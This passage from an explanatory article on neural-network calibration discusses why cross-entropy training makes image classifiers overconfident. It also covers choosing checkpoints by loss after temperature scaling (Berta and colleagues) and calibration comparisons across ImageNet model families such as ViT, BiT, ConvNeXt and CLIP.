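| Wide ResNet | Modified | 79.00 | 8.68 | 0.12 |

The logits shrank in both networks and accuracy hardly changed, as the explanation predicts, but the effect on calibration was small. For ResNet-18 the drop in ECE could be due to chance, and most of the overconfidence remained. One likely reason is that a step at right angles to the weights still increases their norm, by the Pythagorean theorem. The final weight norms for ResNet-18 were almost identical, at 79.69 and 79.72. Temperature scaling worked far better, reducing ECE to 0.015 with either method.

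### Overconfidence without excess parameters

The explanation so far assumes a network that can fit all its training images. Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression, a linear classifier also trained with cross-entropy, is overconfident even when it cannot fit all its training data. In their setting, a logistic model with some true weights generates the labels, and there are too many examples for any weights to get every training label right. The loss therefore reaches its minimum at finite weights, and the weights stop growing.

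Even so, the fitted classifier is overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of examples. A classifier fitted to a limited sample also fits some of the sample's noise, which pulls the weight vector away from the true direction and tends to make it too long.

Suppose the inputs are standard normal variables and the true weight vector has length 2. If the fitted weights are 5% too long and 18 degrees off, Bai and colleagues' formula implies that predictions made with 0.90 confidence are right only about 86% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the extra length and the rest from the wrong direction, which makes the classifier rely partly on inputs that have nothing to do with the label. As a result, when it predicts 0.90, the true probability is on average closer to one half.

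Size still matters, because the effect shrinks in proportion to $d/n$ and so becomes small when data are plentiful. Bai and colleagues note that penalising large weights generally reduces it too. They also found that the direction of the error depends on the model: if a different curve replaces the logistic one in both the data and the classifier, the fitted classifier can be underconfident at some confidence levels. Overconfidence is therefore common under cross-entropy but not mathematically inevitable for every classifier.

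Both cases fit Carrell and colleagues' argument about the gap between training and test performance. Logistic regression with plenty of data has a small gap and little overconfidence, while both can be large in a network that fits every training image but misclassifies a quarter of the test images.

### Why a proper scoring rule does not prevent this

One objection to the claim that cross-entropy causes overconfidence is that it is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. Minimising it should therefore produce calibrated confidence.

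The guarantee applies to the expected loss over all images that could occur, but training minimises the average loss over a limited set. Suppose blurry pictures of a certain kind show a cat 90% of the time and a dog 10% of the time. With an unlimited supply of such pictures, the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, which is again a margin of 2.20. If the training set contains only one such picture, labelled "cat", the loss on it is lowest when that probability is 1. A network flexible enough to fit every training image separately can approach a probability of 1 for the labelled class on all of them.

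Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, made this argument precise. They studied logistic regression with noisy labels and at least as many parameters as examples, so that the classifier can fit every training label, including the misleading ones. They measured calibration error as the mean squared difference between the predicted and the true probability, and proved that

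$$\text{calibration error} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(\text{expected loss} - \text{lowest possible expected loss}\bigr).$$

If training brings the expected loss on new data close to its minimum, the predicted probabilities must be close to the true ones, as the objection says. Whether this happens depends on when training stops. With a well-chosen stopping point, gradient descent approaches the minimum as the number of training examples grows. If it runs indefinitely, the expected loss grows without limit and the calibration error never falls below a fixed positive amount.

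The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists, but finding it exactly would require knowing the true weights, so in practice researchers use the loss on held-out images to decide when to stop. Wu and colleagues also compared early stopping with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which is closely related to weight decay. When they matched the strength of the penalty to the training time, the two methods gave weight vectors that were at most 45 degrees apart and whose lengths differed by a factor of at most about 3.4. Both methods limit the size of the weights, which helps explain why both can improve calibration.

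Carrell and colleagues tested what happens when training data is nearly unlimited. They trained one network on the same 10,000 images 100 times and another on a million different images once each, using the same architecture and loss. The network that saw repeated images became badly overconfident. The one that saw new images had an ECE of no more than about 0.05 across a wide range of error rates during training, so its good calibration was not simply a result of making fewer mistakes. It could not lower its loss by memorising labels, because every batch contained images it had not seen before.

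Most image classifiers are trained on the same pictures many times, so they need either a limit on training or a correction afterwards. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, with 2,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, stopping early kept both the loss and the error rate low. The choice is harder for Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Its validation loss was lowest at epoch 50, but its error was 12.4% at that point and fell to 8.9% with further training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) proves that a similar conflict exists even in regularized logistic regression, where calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different strengths of the penalty on large weights.

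## ResNet-18 followed through training: the best epoch for telling classes apart is not the best for calibration

Most people who train a network keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the lowest loss or the highest accuracy on held-out validation images. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller, Jordan and Bach split the validation loss of a ResNet-18 into calibration error and refinement error after every epoch. The two errors were lowest at different epochs, and neither was lowest at the epoch with the lowest loss.

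### The loss as a sum of two errors

Let $f(X)$ be the list of probabilities that a network outputs for an image $X$, and let $Y$ be the true label, written as a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Now take all the images that get the same output and look at how often each class occurs among them. Those frequencies are

$$C = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid f(X)\,].$$

If a network outputs (0.8, 0.2) for a group of images and 70% of them belong to the first class, $C$ is (0.7, 0.3) for that group. The expected loss under any proper scoring rule $\ell$ is then

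$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(f(X), C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

The function $d$ measures how far the output is from the true frequencies, and $e$ measures how mixed the classes still are among images with the same output. Both depend on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | $d(p, q)$ | $e(q)$ |
|---|---|---|
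| Brier score | $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$ | $\sum_k q_k (1 - q_k)$ |
| Cross-entropy | $\sum_k q_k \log (q_k / p_k)$ | $-\sum_k q_k \log q_k$ |

Sanders found this split into calibration and refinement error for the Brier score in 1963, and Bröcker extended it to proper scoring rules in general in 2009. Unlike ECE, this calibration error covers the full vector of class probabilities. Refinement error is zero if the output always determines the true class and highest if the output gives no information about it.

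Suppose someone saves a cat-or-dog classifier twice, early and late in training, and tests both checkpoints on the same 1,000 images. In each row of the table, accuracy is the same for predicted cats and predicted dogs.

| Checkpoint | Confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.800 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 |
| Late | 0.996 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 |
| Late | 0.825 | 400 | 260 | 0.65 |

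With two classes, the Brier score counts every gap twice, once per class. The early checkpoint has no calibration error, and its refinement error is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.320. The late checkpoint has a calibration error of 0.6 × 2 × 0.096² + 0.4 × 2 × 0.175² = 0.036 and a refinement error of 0.6 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.290.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
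|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 0.000 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Late | 80% | 0.036 | 0.290 | 0.326 |

Before scaling, the early checkpoint has the better Brier score. Dividing the late checkpoint's logits by 2.5 lowers its confidences to about 0.90 and 0.65, which removes nearly all of its calibration error and leaves a Brier score of 0.290. Temperature scaling can't improve the early checkpoint, because its confidence already matches its accuracy.

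These two checkpoints have the same accuracy, but the late one has lower refinement error because its confidence partly shows which of its answers are doubtful.

Some researchers use "refinement" more loosely, to mean how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) measures it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, the early checkpoint's AUC is 0.50 and the late one's is 0.69.

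### Fitting a temperature after every epoch

The formula is no help in practice until someone can estimate $C$, and on real data hardly any two images get exactly the same output. Berta's group got around this by proving that refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any relabelling of the outputs can reach:

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \, \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)].$$

Here $g$ can be any function that turns one list of probabilities into another, and the best choice replaces each output with $C$. Calibration error is the loss that this replacement removes. Recalibrating a network therefore measures both errors, at least approximately.

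Searching through every possible $g$ on a few thousand validation images would just memorise their labels. Berta's group therefore allowed only temperature scaling, which has a single number to fit. After each epoch, they

1. computed the cross-entropy on the validation images,
2. fitted the temperature that made this cross-entropy as low as possible, and
3. took the cross-entropy after scaling as the refinement error and the drop as the calibration error.

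Finding the best temperature takes little extra computation. Cross-entropy is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and about 30 rounds of halving the search interval are enough to find it.

Temperature scaling is also safe for this purpose because it never maps two different outputs to the same value, so it loses no information and leaves the true refinement error unchanged. For two-class problems, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) concludes that any improvement temperature scaling brings in expected cross-entropy comes entirely from lower calibration error. Other kinds of recalibration can lose useful information. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues describe a tumour classifier that gives every image it labels malignant the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on such images. The classifier is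 well calibrated, but a doctor can no longer use its confidence to tell clear cases from doubtful ones.

Berta's group trained the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. Calibration error was lowest early in the run and then grew, as one would expect once the network has fitted its training images and keeps enlarging its logits. Refinement error kept falling and reached its minimum after the validation loss did. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have kept a network that was already miscalibrated and had not finished learning to separate the classes.

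The epoch that minimises the sum of calibration error and refinement error usually minimises neither one. At that epoch their slopes cancel, so if calibration error is rising, refinement error must still be falling at the same rate. Stopping earlier would then give better calibration, while stopping later would give better separation between classes.

Berta's group chose the training settings to make the effect stand out. They left out weight decay, which lets the logits grow more freely, and lowered the learning rate smoothly to avoid sudden jumps in the curves. The plot is good evidence that the two minima can fall at different epochs, but it does not show how far apart they are under ordinary training settings.

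### What the later checkpoint gains

Their remedy is to ignore calibration during training and correct it afterwards. They keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, then apply that temperature. They tested this on a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet with weight decay, training each network ten times per dataset and reserving 10% of the training images for validation. The table shows the average test cross-entropy for three ways of choosing the epoch. All figures are after temperature scaling, so the differences come only from the choice of checkpoint.

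| Dataset | Network | Lowest loss | Highest accuracy | Lowest loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

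Compared with stopping at the lowest loss, the new rule cuts cross-entropy by about 3% on CIFAR-100 and by 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10. It makes almost no difference on SVHN. The gains are modest, but the only extra computation is the repeated temperature fits, and the gain on CIFAR-100 is clearly larger than the uncertainty across the ten runs.

The CIFAR-100 results also show that refinement can improve in real networks without a gain in accuracy. ResNet-18 classified 73.2% of test images correctly at the checkpoint with the lowest loss and 73.0% at the one with the lowest loss after scaling. The second checkpoint still had better probabilities, with an ECE of 0.016 against 0.019. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was higher at the second checkpoint, at 95.1% against 94.6%.

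Fitting a temperature after every epoch may be inconvenient, and Berta's group suggest using the plain Brier score instead because it is less sensitive to overconfidence. It worked just as well for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (0.154), but on CIFAR-100 it was hardly better than stopping on cross-entropy (1.014).

### Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy

Many researchers keep the most accurate checkpoint. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues did so "as per norm" for every method they compared. This is reasonable if you intend to recalibrate. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, so choosing a checkpoint by accuracy doesn't cut training short when overconfidence appears. In four of the six rows above, it led to a lower final cross-entropy than stopping on the loss did.

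But accuracy is a crude guide. Choosing the epoch by loss after scaling did better in all six rows, though only slightly on CIFAR-10, and accuracy was the worst of the three rules on SVHN. Accuracy changes only when an image crosses from right to wrong or back, so late in training a handful of validation images can decide which epoch is chosen. Berta's group saw larger failures on tabular data, where stopping on accuracy often gave poor cross-entropy even after scaling.

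The most accurate checkpoint is a riskier choice for someone who uses the softmax outputs as they are, because it has whatever overconfidence has built up by then. This probably affects comparisons between architectures too. If researchers report the raw ECE of each network at its most accurate epoch, part of the difference between two networks may reflect how late in training each one's accuracy peaked.

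A year before Berta's group, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) recommended in *Post-Hoc Reversal* that checkpoints be chosen by their performance after correction, though they did not connect this to refinement. They trained ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images with several sets of labels, some containing many human mistakes. With the worst set, in which about 40% of the labels were wrong, they saw the same mismatch between test loss and test error as Guo and colleagues. After temperature scaling, the two curves agreed again.

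Ranjan and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing the epoch for a network that they corrected by averaging its weights over past epochs and scaling its temperature:

| Labels | Test loss, chosen before correction | Test loss, chosen after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.269 | 0.270 |
| About 17% wrong | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| About 40% wrong | 1.483 | 1.443 |

With clean labels, choosing epochs after temperature correction brought no gain. With 17% wrong labels, it improved the loss and also lowered the test error from 27.13% to 24.84%. The lower error must come from averaging a different set of epochs, not from the temperature, and some of the improvement in loss probably does too.

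Corrections also changed the best network size. With the worst labels, single ResNet-18s did best with about 10 filters in their first layers, rather than the usual 64. Ensembles of weight-averaged networks did best with about 25 filters by scaled loss and about 50 by error. Someone comparing only the raw networks would have concluded that the wider ones wasted computation.

### The same split in logistic regression

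To check whether this mismatch is specific to deep networks or a particular training schedule, Berta's group analysed a case simple enough to solve. The inputs of two equally common classes follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means, and a linear classifier with weights $w$ separates them. Two numbers determine the classifier's performance: what they call its expertise, $a$, which depends only on the direction of the weights, and its confidence level, $s$, which measures their length.

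The error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Refinement error also depends only on $a$ and falls as $a$ rises. Calibration error is zero exactly when $s = a$. A classifier with $a = 2$ gets about 16% of new examples wrong whatever the value of $s$. If $s = 4$, it is overconfident, and dividing its logits by 2 corrects this. In this model, a single temperature removes all the calibration error.

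In regularized logistic regression, the strength of the penalty on large weights affects both $a$ and $s$, and $a$ need not be highest at the strength where $s$ equals $a$. Berta's group calculated both errors in the limit of many examples and many input features. With half as many features as examples and a best achievable error rate of 10%, choosing the penalty by refinement error and then rescaling gave 2% lower cross-entropy than choosing the penalty by the loss. Simulations with 2,000 examples agreed closely with the theory. Under other conditions, the gain reached 25%.

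If most features are about equally informative, calibration error usually reaches its minimum before refinement error, as it does in image classifiers. The order reverses when a few good features are mixed with many poor ones, which Berta's group suggest might happen in genomics.

In this model, error rate and refinement error both depend on $a$ alone, so they are lowest at the same penalty, and choosing by accuracy gives the same result as choosing by refinement. The case for measuring refinement directly therefore rests on the experiments, where validation sets are finite and a real network's probabilities can improve without its predicted labels improving.

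### How far to trust the estimate

Temperature scaling covers only a tiny fraction of the functions $g$ in the theorem. Even with unlimited validation data, the loss after scaling would usually be somewhat above the true refinement error, and never below it. The refinement estimate therefore includes any miscalibration that one temperature cannot fix, so a network that is underconfident on some images and overconfident on others could look worse at separating classes than it is. This excess does not affect comparisons between epochs if it stays constant, but if it grows during training, the method will stop too early.

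More flexible functions, such as isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve in a two-class problem, leave less miscalibration but overfit small validation sets more easily. Even temperature scaling looks slightly better than it is when it is fitted and measured on the same images. Berta's group checked this on tabular data by using five-fold cross-validation on the validation set to fit and measure on separate examples, and it made no noticeable difference.

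Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, also estimate $C$, but without choosing a recalibration function. They average the labels of images with similar outputs, giving the closest ones the most weight. Their estimate converges to the true value as the number of images $n$ grows, and its bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. But with 100 classes, two outputs can differ in 99 independent ways, so few images have others with similar outputs.

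Every version of the method needs held-out images, which then can't be used for training. In the tabular experiments, the method's advantage over stopping on the loss became clear only at around 10,000 examples, with 1,600 of them used for validation. A medical collection such as BUSI is far smaller, with 780 ultrasound images in total.

Sometimes there is also little calibration error left to correct. Fredsgaard and Schmidt used 5% of the data to decide when to stop training several kinds of ensemble, including one of four Wide ResNets, and then fitted a temperature on the same 5%. Temperature scaling brought no consistent improvement, and they attributed this to the models already being well regularized.

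Leaving calibration until after training may not always work. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, found that weight decay makes networks harder to recalibrate, so they end up worse calibrated even after recalibration. If so, two checkpoints with the same accuracy may differ in how much temperature scaling can improve their calibration. Selecting a checkpoint by its loss after scaling at least takes this into account, unlike selecting by accuracy.

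In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) reject the two-stage approach. They argue that many different sets of weights fit the training images about equally well, and that choosing one before calibrating rules out others that might have been better calibrated. Instead, they train the whole network at once with ordinary cross-entropy, using a lower learning rate for the final layer than for the rest. Their method needs no separate calibration data.

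With a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, this gave a test cross-entropy of 1.08, against 1.78 for ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. Accuracy also rose from 65.04% to 70.46%, so much of the gap probably comes from better separation of the classes. On CIFAR-10, both methods had a cross-entropy of 0.38. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network was also a weak baseline. The much smaller ResNet-18 of Berta's group, trained with a different recipe, reached 73.0% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.983 by refining first and calibrating afterwards.

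## 180 ImageNet models in 2021: accurate networks that were also well calibrated

Most of the overconfident networks described so far were trained on a few tens of thousands of CIFAR images. By 2021, the developers of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers pretrained their networks on a much larger collection of images, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on ImageNet. Some of these networks had no convolutions. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 classifiers from 16 families to see whether the 2017 finding of Guo and colleagues still held. The best families had both low error and low ECE, and they concluded that more accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated.

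### The models and the measurements

The main comparison covers seven families. Two of them are AlexNet, the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet challenge, and ResNeXt-WSL, a convolutional network that learned from the hashtags on social media pictures. The other five are:

- ViT, the Vision Transformer, which relates the patches of a picture by attention, a mechanism from language models
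- MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, only plain stacks of fully connected layers
- BiT (Big Transfer), a ResNet with pretraining on a large labelled collection
- SimCLR, a ResNet with pretraining on pictures without labels
- CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures and classifies ImageNet pictures without training on them

Each family comes in several sizes. BiT-R50x1 has 50 layers and about 25 million parameters, while BiT-R152x4 has 152 layers, each four times as wide, and 937 million parameters.

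Minderer and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on 10,000 of ImageNet's validation images and measured the model's calibration on the other 40,000. They sorted the 40,000 predictions by confidence and divided them into 100 bins of 400, a method called equal-mass binning. Most earlier studies used equal-width bins, which can hold thousands of predictions or hardly any.

### Low error and low ECE in the same network

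Even before temperature scaling, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the ImageNet networks of 2017. The largest ViT, H/14, misclassified 11.8% of the images and had an ECE of 0.017. It made about half as many mistakes as the ResNet-152 of Guo and colleagues, and its ECE was lower than the 0.019 that ResNet-152 reached after temperature scaling.

Several families overlapped before temperature scaling and separated clearly after it. Details such as training length affect a network's average confidence and can hide other differences between families. Temperature scaling corrects the average and makes the comparison fairer.

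ECE can be misleading when measured before temperature scaling, as it was for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, another convolutional family in the study. This was the only family trained with label smoothing, and it was strongly underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. Its ECE fell on blurred or otherwise damaged images because most networks become more overconfident on such images, and here that shift offset the underconfidence. After temperature scaling, its ECE rose with the damage, as in every other family.

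Minderer and colleagues also trained EfficientNets with different amounts of label smoothing. Some smoothing gave the lowest ECE on damaged pictures before scaling, but after scaling, the network trained without smoothing was best at every level of damage.

### Comparing families on two measures at once

If one network is more accurate and another is better calibrated, neither is better overall. Minderer and colleagues therefore compared networks by Pareto dominance. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network dominates it.

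Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared BiT and ViT with two newer families, ConvNeXt and Swin. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers, and Swin is a transformer that applies attention within small, shifting windows. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and the figures given here are without temperature scaling. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that people can classify but that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

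| Network | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) | ECE on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.03 | 0.035 | 10.97 | 0.429 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 78.16 | 0.094 | 30.84 | 0.299 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.29 | 0.023 | 58.23 | 0.076 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.01 | 0.014 | 24.17 | 0.229 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.38 | 0.018 | 47.08 | 0.120 |
| Swin-B | 84.71 | 0.084 | 49.72 | 0.088 |
| Swin-L | 85.83 | 0.055 | 59.52 | 0.062 |

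On ordinary ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L dominates both Swins and both BiTs on accuracy and ECE. ViT-L/16 and ViT-B/16 are less accurate than ConvNeXt-L but have lower ECEs, with ViT-B/16 the lowest of all. These three networks are the Pareto-optimal ones in the table.

In most of the model families that Minderer and colleagues studied, larger networks were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated after temperature scaling. From the small ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, for example, error fell from 19.4% to 11.8% while ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.017. ResNeXt-WSL was the exception, since its larger versions were better on both measures.

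ViT's curve lies below BiT's, so at any given accuracy a ViT has the lower ECE. Making a BiT larger or smaller only moves it along BiT's curve. Minderer and colleagues therefore argue that size cannot fully explain why the families differ. Their argument doesn't depend much on how they measured ECE, because the Pareto-optimal networks rarely changed from one version of ECE to another. The trend within a family depends more on the measure, and among the BiT models even its direction changes with the number of bins.

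### More pretraining data and longer pretraining

Pretraining is another possible explanation, because the families had seen very different amounts of data. Minderer and colleagues tested this by comparing BiT models pretrained on different datasets, including JFT-300, an internal Google collection. The ECEs were measured after temperature scaling.

| Pretraining collection | Images | ECE, BiT-R50x1 | ECE, BiT-R101x3 |
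|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

"Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" describes the increase in pretraining data as 300-fold, though it is closer to 230-fold. Accuracy improved with more data, especially in the larger networks, but the ECE of BiT-R50x1 hardly changed. The ECE of BiT-R101x3 varied more, but in no consistent direction. BiT was worse calibrated than ViT and better calibrated than SimCLR with every pretraining dataset.

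The three versions of each network also differed in pretraining length, so Minderer and colleagues varied one factor at a time in further experiments. Using more images for the same number of training steps had no consistent effect on ECE. Longer pretraining made networks more accurate but worse calibrated. Pretraining BiT-R101x3 for about ten times as many steps lowered its error from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

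In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured 326 ImageNet models and found that networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset were better calibrated than similar networks trained on ImageNet alone. Average calibration error fell from 0.0048 to 0.0026 in convolutional networks and from 0.0046 to 0.0027 in transformers. Their measure combines ECE with a related error that uses equal-mass bins, and its values are far smaller than the ECEs in the tables here, so only comparisons within their study are meaningful.

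The two results may be compatible. Minderer and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on ECE after temperature scaling, while Hesse and colleagues evaluated the models as published. More data could bring a network's average confidence closer to its accuracy, which would lower the calibration error before temperature scaling but make little difference afterward. BiT might also be an unusual family, and Minderer and colleagues varied pretraining data only in that family.

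The effect of training time isn't settled either. Hesse and colleagues compared three versions of a modern training recipe that differ mainly in training length. Calibration error was 0.0048 after 100 epochs, 0.0026 after 300 and 0.0030 after 600. Longer training helped at first, the opposite of what happened with BiT.

### When the pictures change

A user's photographs rarely look exactly like the training set. Minderer and colleagues tested this distribution shift with ImageNet-C, which contains images damaged in 15 ways, such as blur and compression, at five strengths each. They also used ImageNet-A, a newly collected ImageNet test set called ImageNet-V2, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

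Error and ECE both generally rose with the damage, but ECE rose more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families. To summarise the relationship, Minderer and colleagues fitted a curve to each family's results on ImageNet-C after temperature scaling:

$$\text{ECE} \approx a \times \text{error}^{\,k}$$

The fitted values were $a = 0.09$ and $k = 0.98$ for ViT, and $a = 0.23$ and $k = 1.31$ for BiT. When damage makes half the predictions wrong, these curves give an ECE of about 0.046 for ViT and 0.093 for BiT, so the gap between confidence and accuracy would be about half as large for ViT.

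On clean images, the larger models in most families had slightly higher ECEs than the smaller ones, but under heavy corruption they had lower ECEs, especially after temperature scaling. Someone who expects poor images therefore has less reason to choose a small network for its calibration.

The figures from Pinto and colleagues only partly support this. BiT-R152x4 has a much higher ECE than BiT-R50x1 on ordinary ImageNet and a much lower one on ImageNet-A. But the larger network is still worse on ImageNet-V2, at 0.158 against 0.085, and on a set of sketches. These are raw figures, so the larger network's general overconfidence may hide the benefit that Minderer and colleagues saw after scaling. ImageNet-A is also especially hard for BiT, which is a ResNet, because the dataset's makers chose pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

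### The cost of a mistake and the cost of abstaining

Suppose a hospital must choose between BiT-R152x4, whose error rate is lower by 0.08, and BiT-R50x1, whose ECE is lower by 0.009. Minderer and colleagues worked out which would cost less in selective prediction, where the user can abstain from using a prediction and, for instance, send the image to a doctor. Abstaining has a fixed cost, $c_a$, and a wrong prediction that the user accepts has a higher one, $c_m$. If the user abstains on a share $r$ of the images and a share $e_r$ of the accepted predictions is wrong, the average cost per image is

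$$\text{cost} = r\,c_a + (1-r)\,e_r\,c_m.$$

They compared the two networks at the same abstention rate, so the first term is equal for both. The total is therefore lower for the network that makes fewer mistakes on the images it keeps.

A hypothetical example shows why the more accurate network is usually the better choice. Out of 1,000 images, one network gets 150 wrong and another gets 230 wrong, a difference in accuracy of 0.08. For each network, the user abstains on the 300 images with the lowest confidence, which include 60% of its mistakes. That leaves 60 mistakes for the first network and 92 for the second. If each mistake adds 10 penalty points and each abstention adds 1, the totals are 900 and 1,220. For the second network to have the lower total, more than 74% of its mistakes would have to be among its 300 least confident images.

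In the actual comparison, BiT-R152x4 had the lower total penalty at abstention rates up to 70%, whatever the ratio between the two penalties. At higher rates, the user keeps only the most confident predictions. Both networks make few mistakes on these, so the gap in overall accuracy matters less. Minderer and colleagues got similar results in their other model families and advise choosing the most accurate model available in this situation.

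Their test leaves out the main use of calibration, which is setting a confidence threshold in advance. With a fixed abstention rate, only the order of the confidences matters, so confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would lead to the same decisions as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Suppose instead that a user has to choose a threshold, and that a mistake has a loss of 10 and an abstention a loss of 1. Accepting a prediction that is right with probability $p$ has an average loss of $10(1-p)$, so abstaining is better whenever $p$ is below 0.9. If a network reports 0.92 for predictions that are right only 87% of the time, the user would accept them at an average loss of 1.3 instead of abstaining at a loss of 1.

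An ECE difference of 0.009 is usually too small to change the choice of model, since it is less than one percentage point of confidence and the accuracy difference is eight points. The choice is harder among the raw networks that Pinto and colleagues tested, where BiT-R152x4 is only 4.1 points more accurate than BiT-R50x1 and its ECE is 5.9 points higher. A hospital with some labelled images could fit a temperature before choosing, but one without them would have to weigh accuracy against calibration.

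Galil and colleagues found exceptions to the advice to choose the most accurate model. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, is more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small Vision Transformer, but its accuracy on the remaining images never exceeds 95%, however many images the user abstains on. The ViT exceeds 95% whenever the user abstains on more than half the images, which is well within the range of abstention rates where the more accurate BiT model did better. The advice is reasonable within a family, but between families it is worth checking how well each network's confidence separates its mistakes from its correct predictions.

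### Architecture or training?

Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was "a major determinant" of calibration, because neither size nor pretraining fully explained the differences between families, and the two best calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, had no convolutions. But the families also differed in training loss, data augmentation and other settings. Architecture also can't explain why BiT was better calibrated than SimCLR at the same accuracy, since both are ResNets.

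*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) separated the two factors more directly. It compared a ConvNeXt and a ViT of similar size, each in a supervised version (trained on labelled images) and a CLIP version. All the ECEs below use 15 bins and no temperature scaling.

| Network | Training | ImageNet, base size | ImageNet, large size | ImageNet-R, base size | ImageNet-R, large size |
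|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Supervised | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| ViT | Supervised | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| ConvNeXt | CLIP | 0.085 | 0.017 | 0.141 | 0.080 |
| ViT | CLIP | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.133 | 0.094 |

For base-size models on ImageNet, switching between supervised and CLIP training changes ECE by 0.060 for ConvNeXt and 0.030 for ViT. Switching between the two architectures changes it by only 0.018 with supervised training and 0.012 with CLIP training. Vishniakov and colleagues conclude that the training data and objective could matter more than architecture. Their supervised ConvNeXt was also better calibrated than the supervised ViT at every size they compared, so convolutions do not prevent good calibration. They note that the convolutional networks the 2021 study compared with ViT were all older designs.

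Both large CLIP models, however, have a lower ECE on ImageNet than the supervised versions, so CLIP training doesn't always produce overconfidence. The large CLIP models learned from two billion captioned pictures and the base models from 400 million, so either the extra data or the extra size could explain the lower ECE. The comparison between base models is also uneven, because the supervised networks had trained on ImageNet's classes and were 85.5% accurate, while the CLIP models had no such training and reached about 67%.

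Minderer and colleagues had called CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, and Galil and colleagues measured an ECE of only 0.013 for the best version they tested. The disagreement seems to come largely from the training images. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 83 CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. The earlier favourable results came mainly from OpenAI models trained on the company's own collection, WIT. Calibration was different for models trained on the public LAION collection, and those trained on only 80 million images were much worse calibrated than standard classifiers.

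The wording of the class descriptions also affects calibration. CLIP compares a picture with short texts such as "a photo of a dog", and users often average 80 such templates. Tu and colleagues found that using a single template gave a lower ECE than using all 80, although accuracy generally fell.

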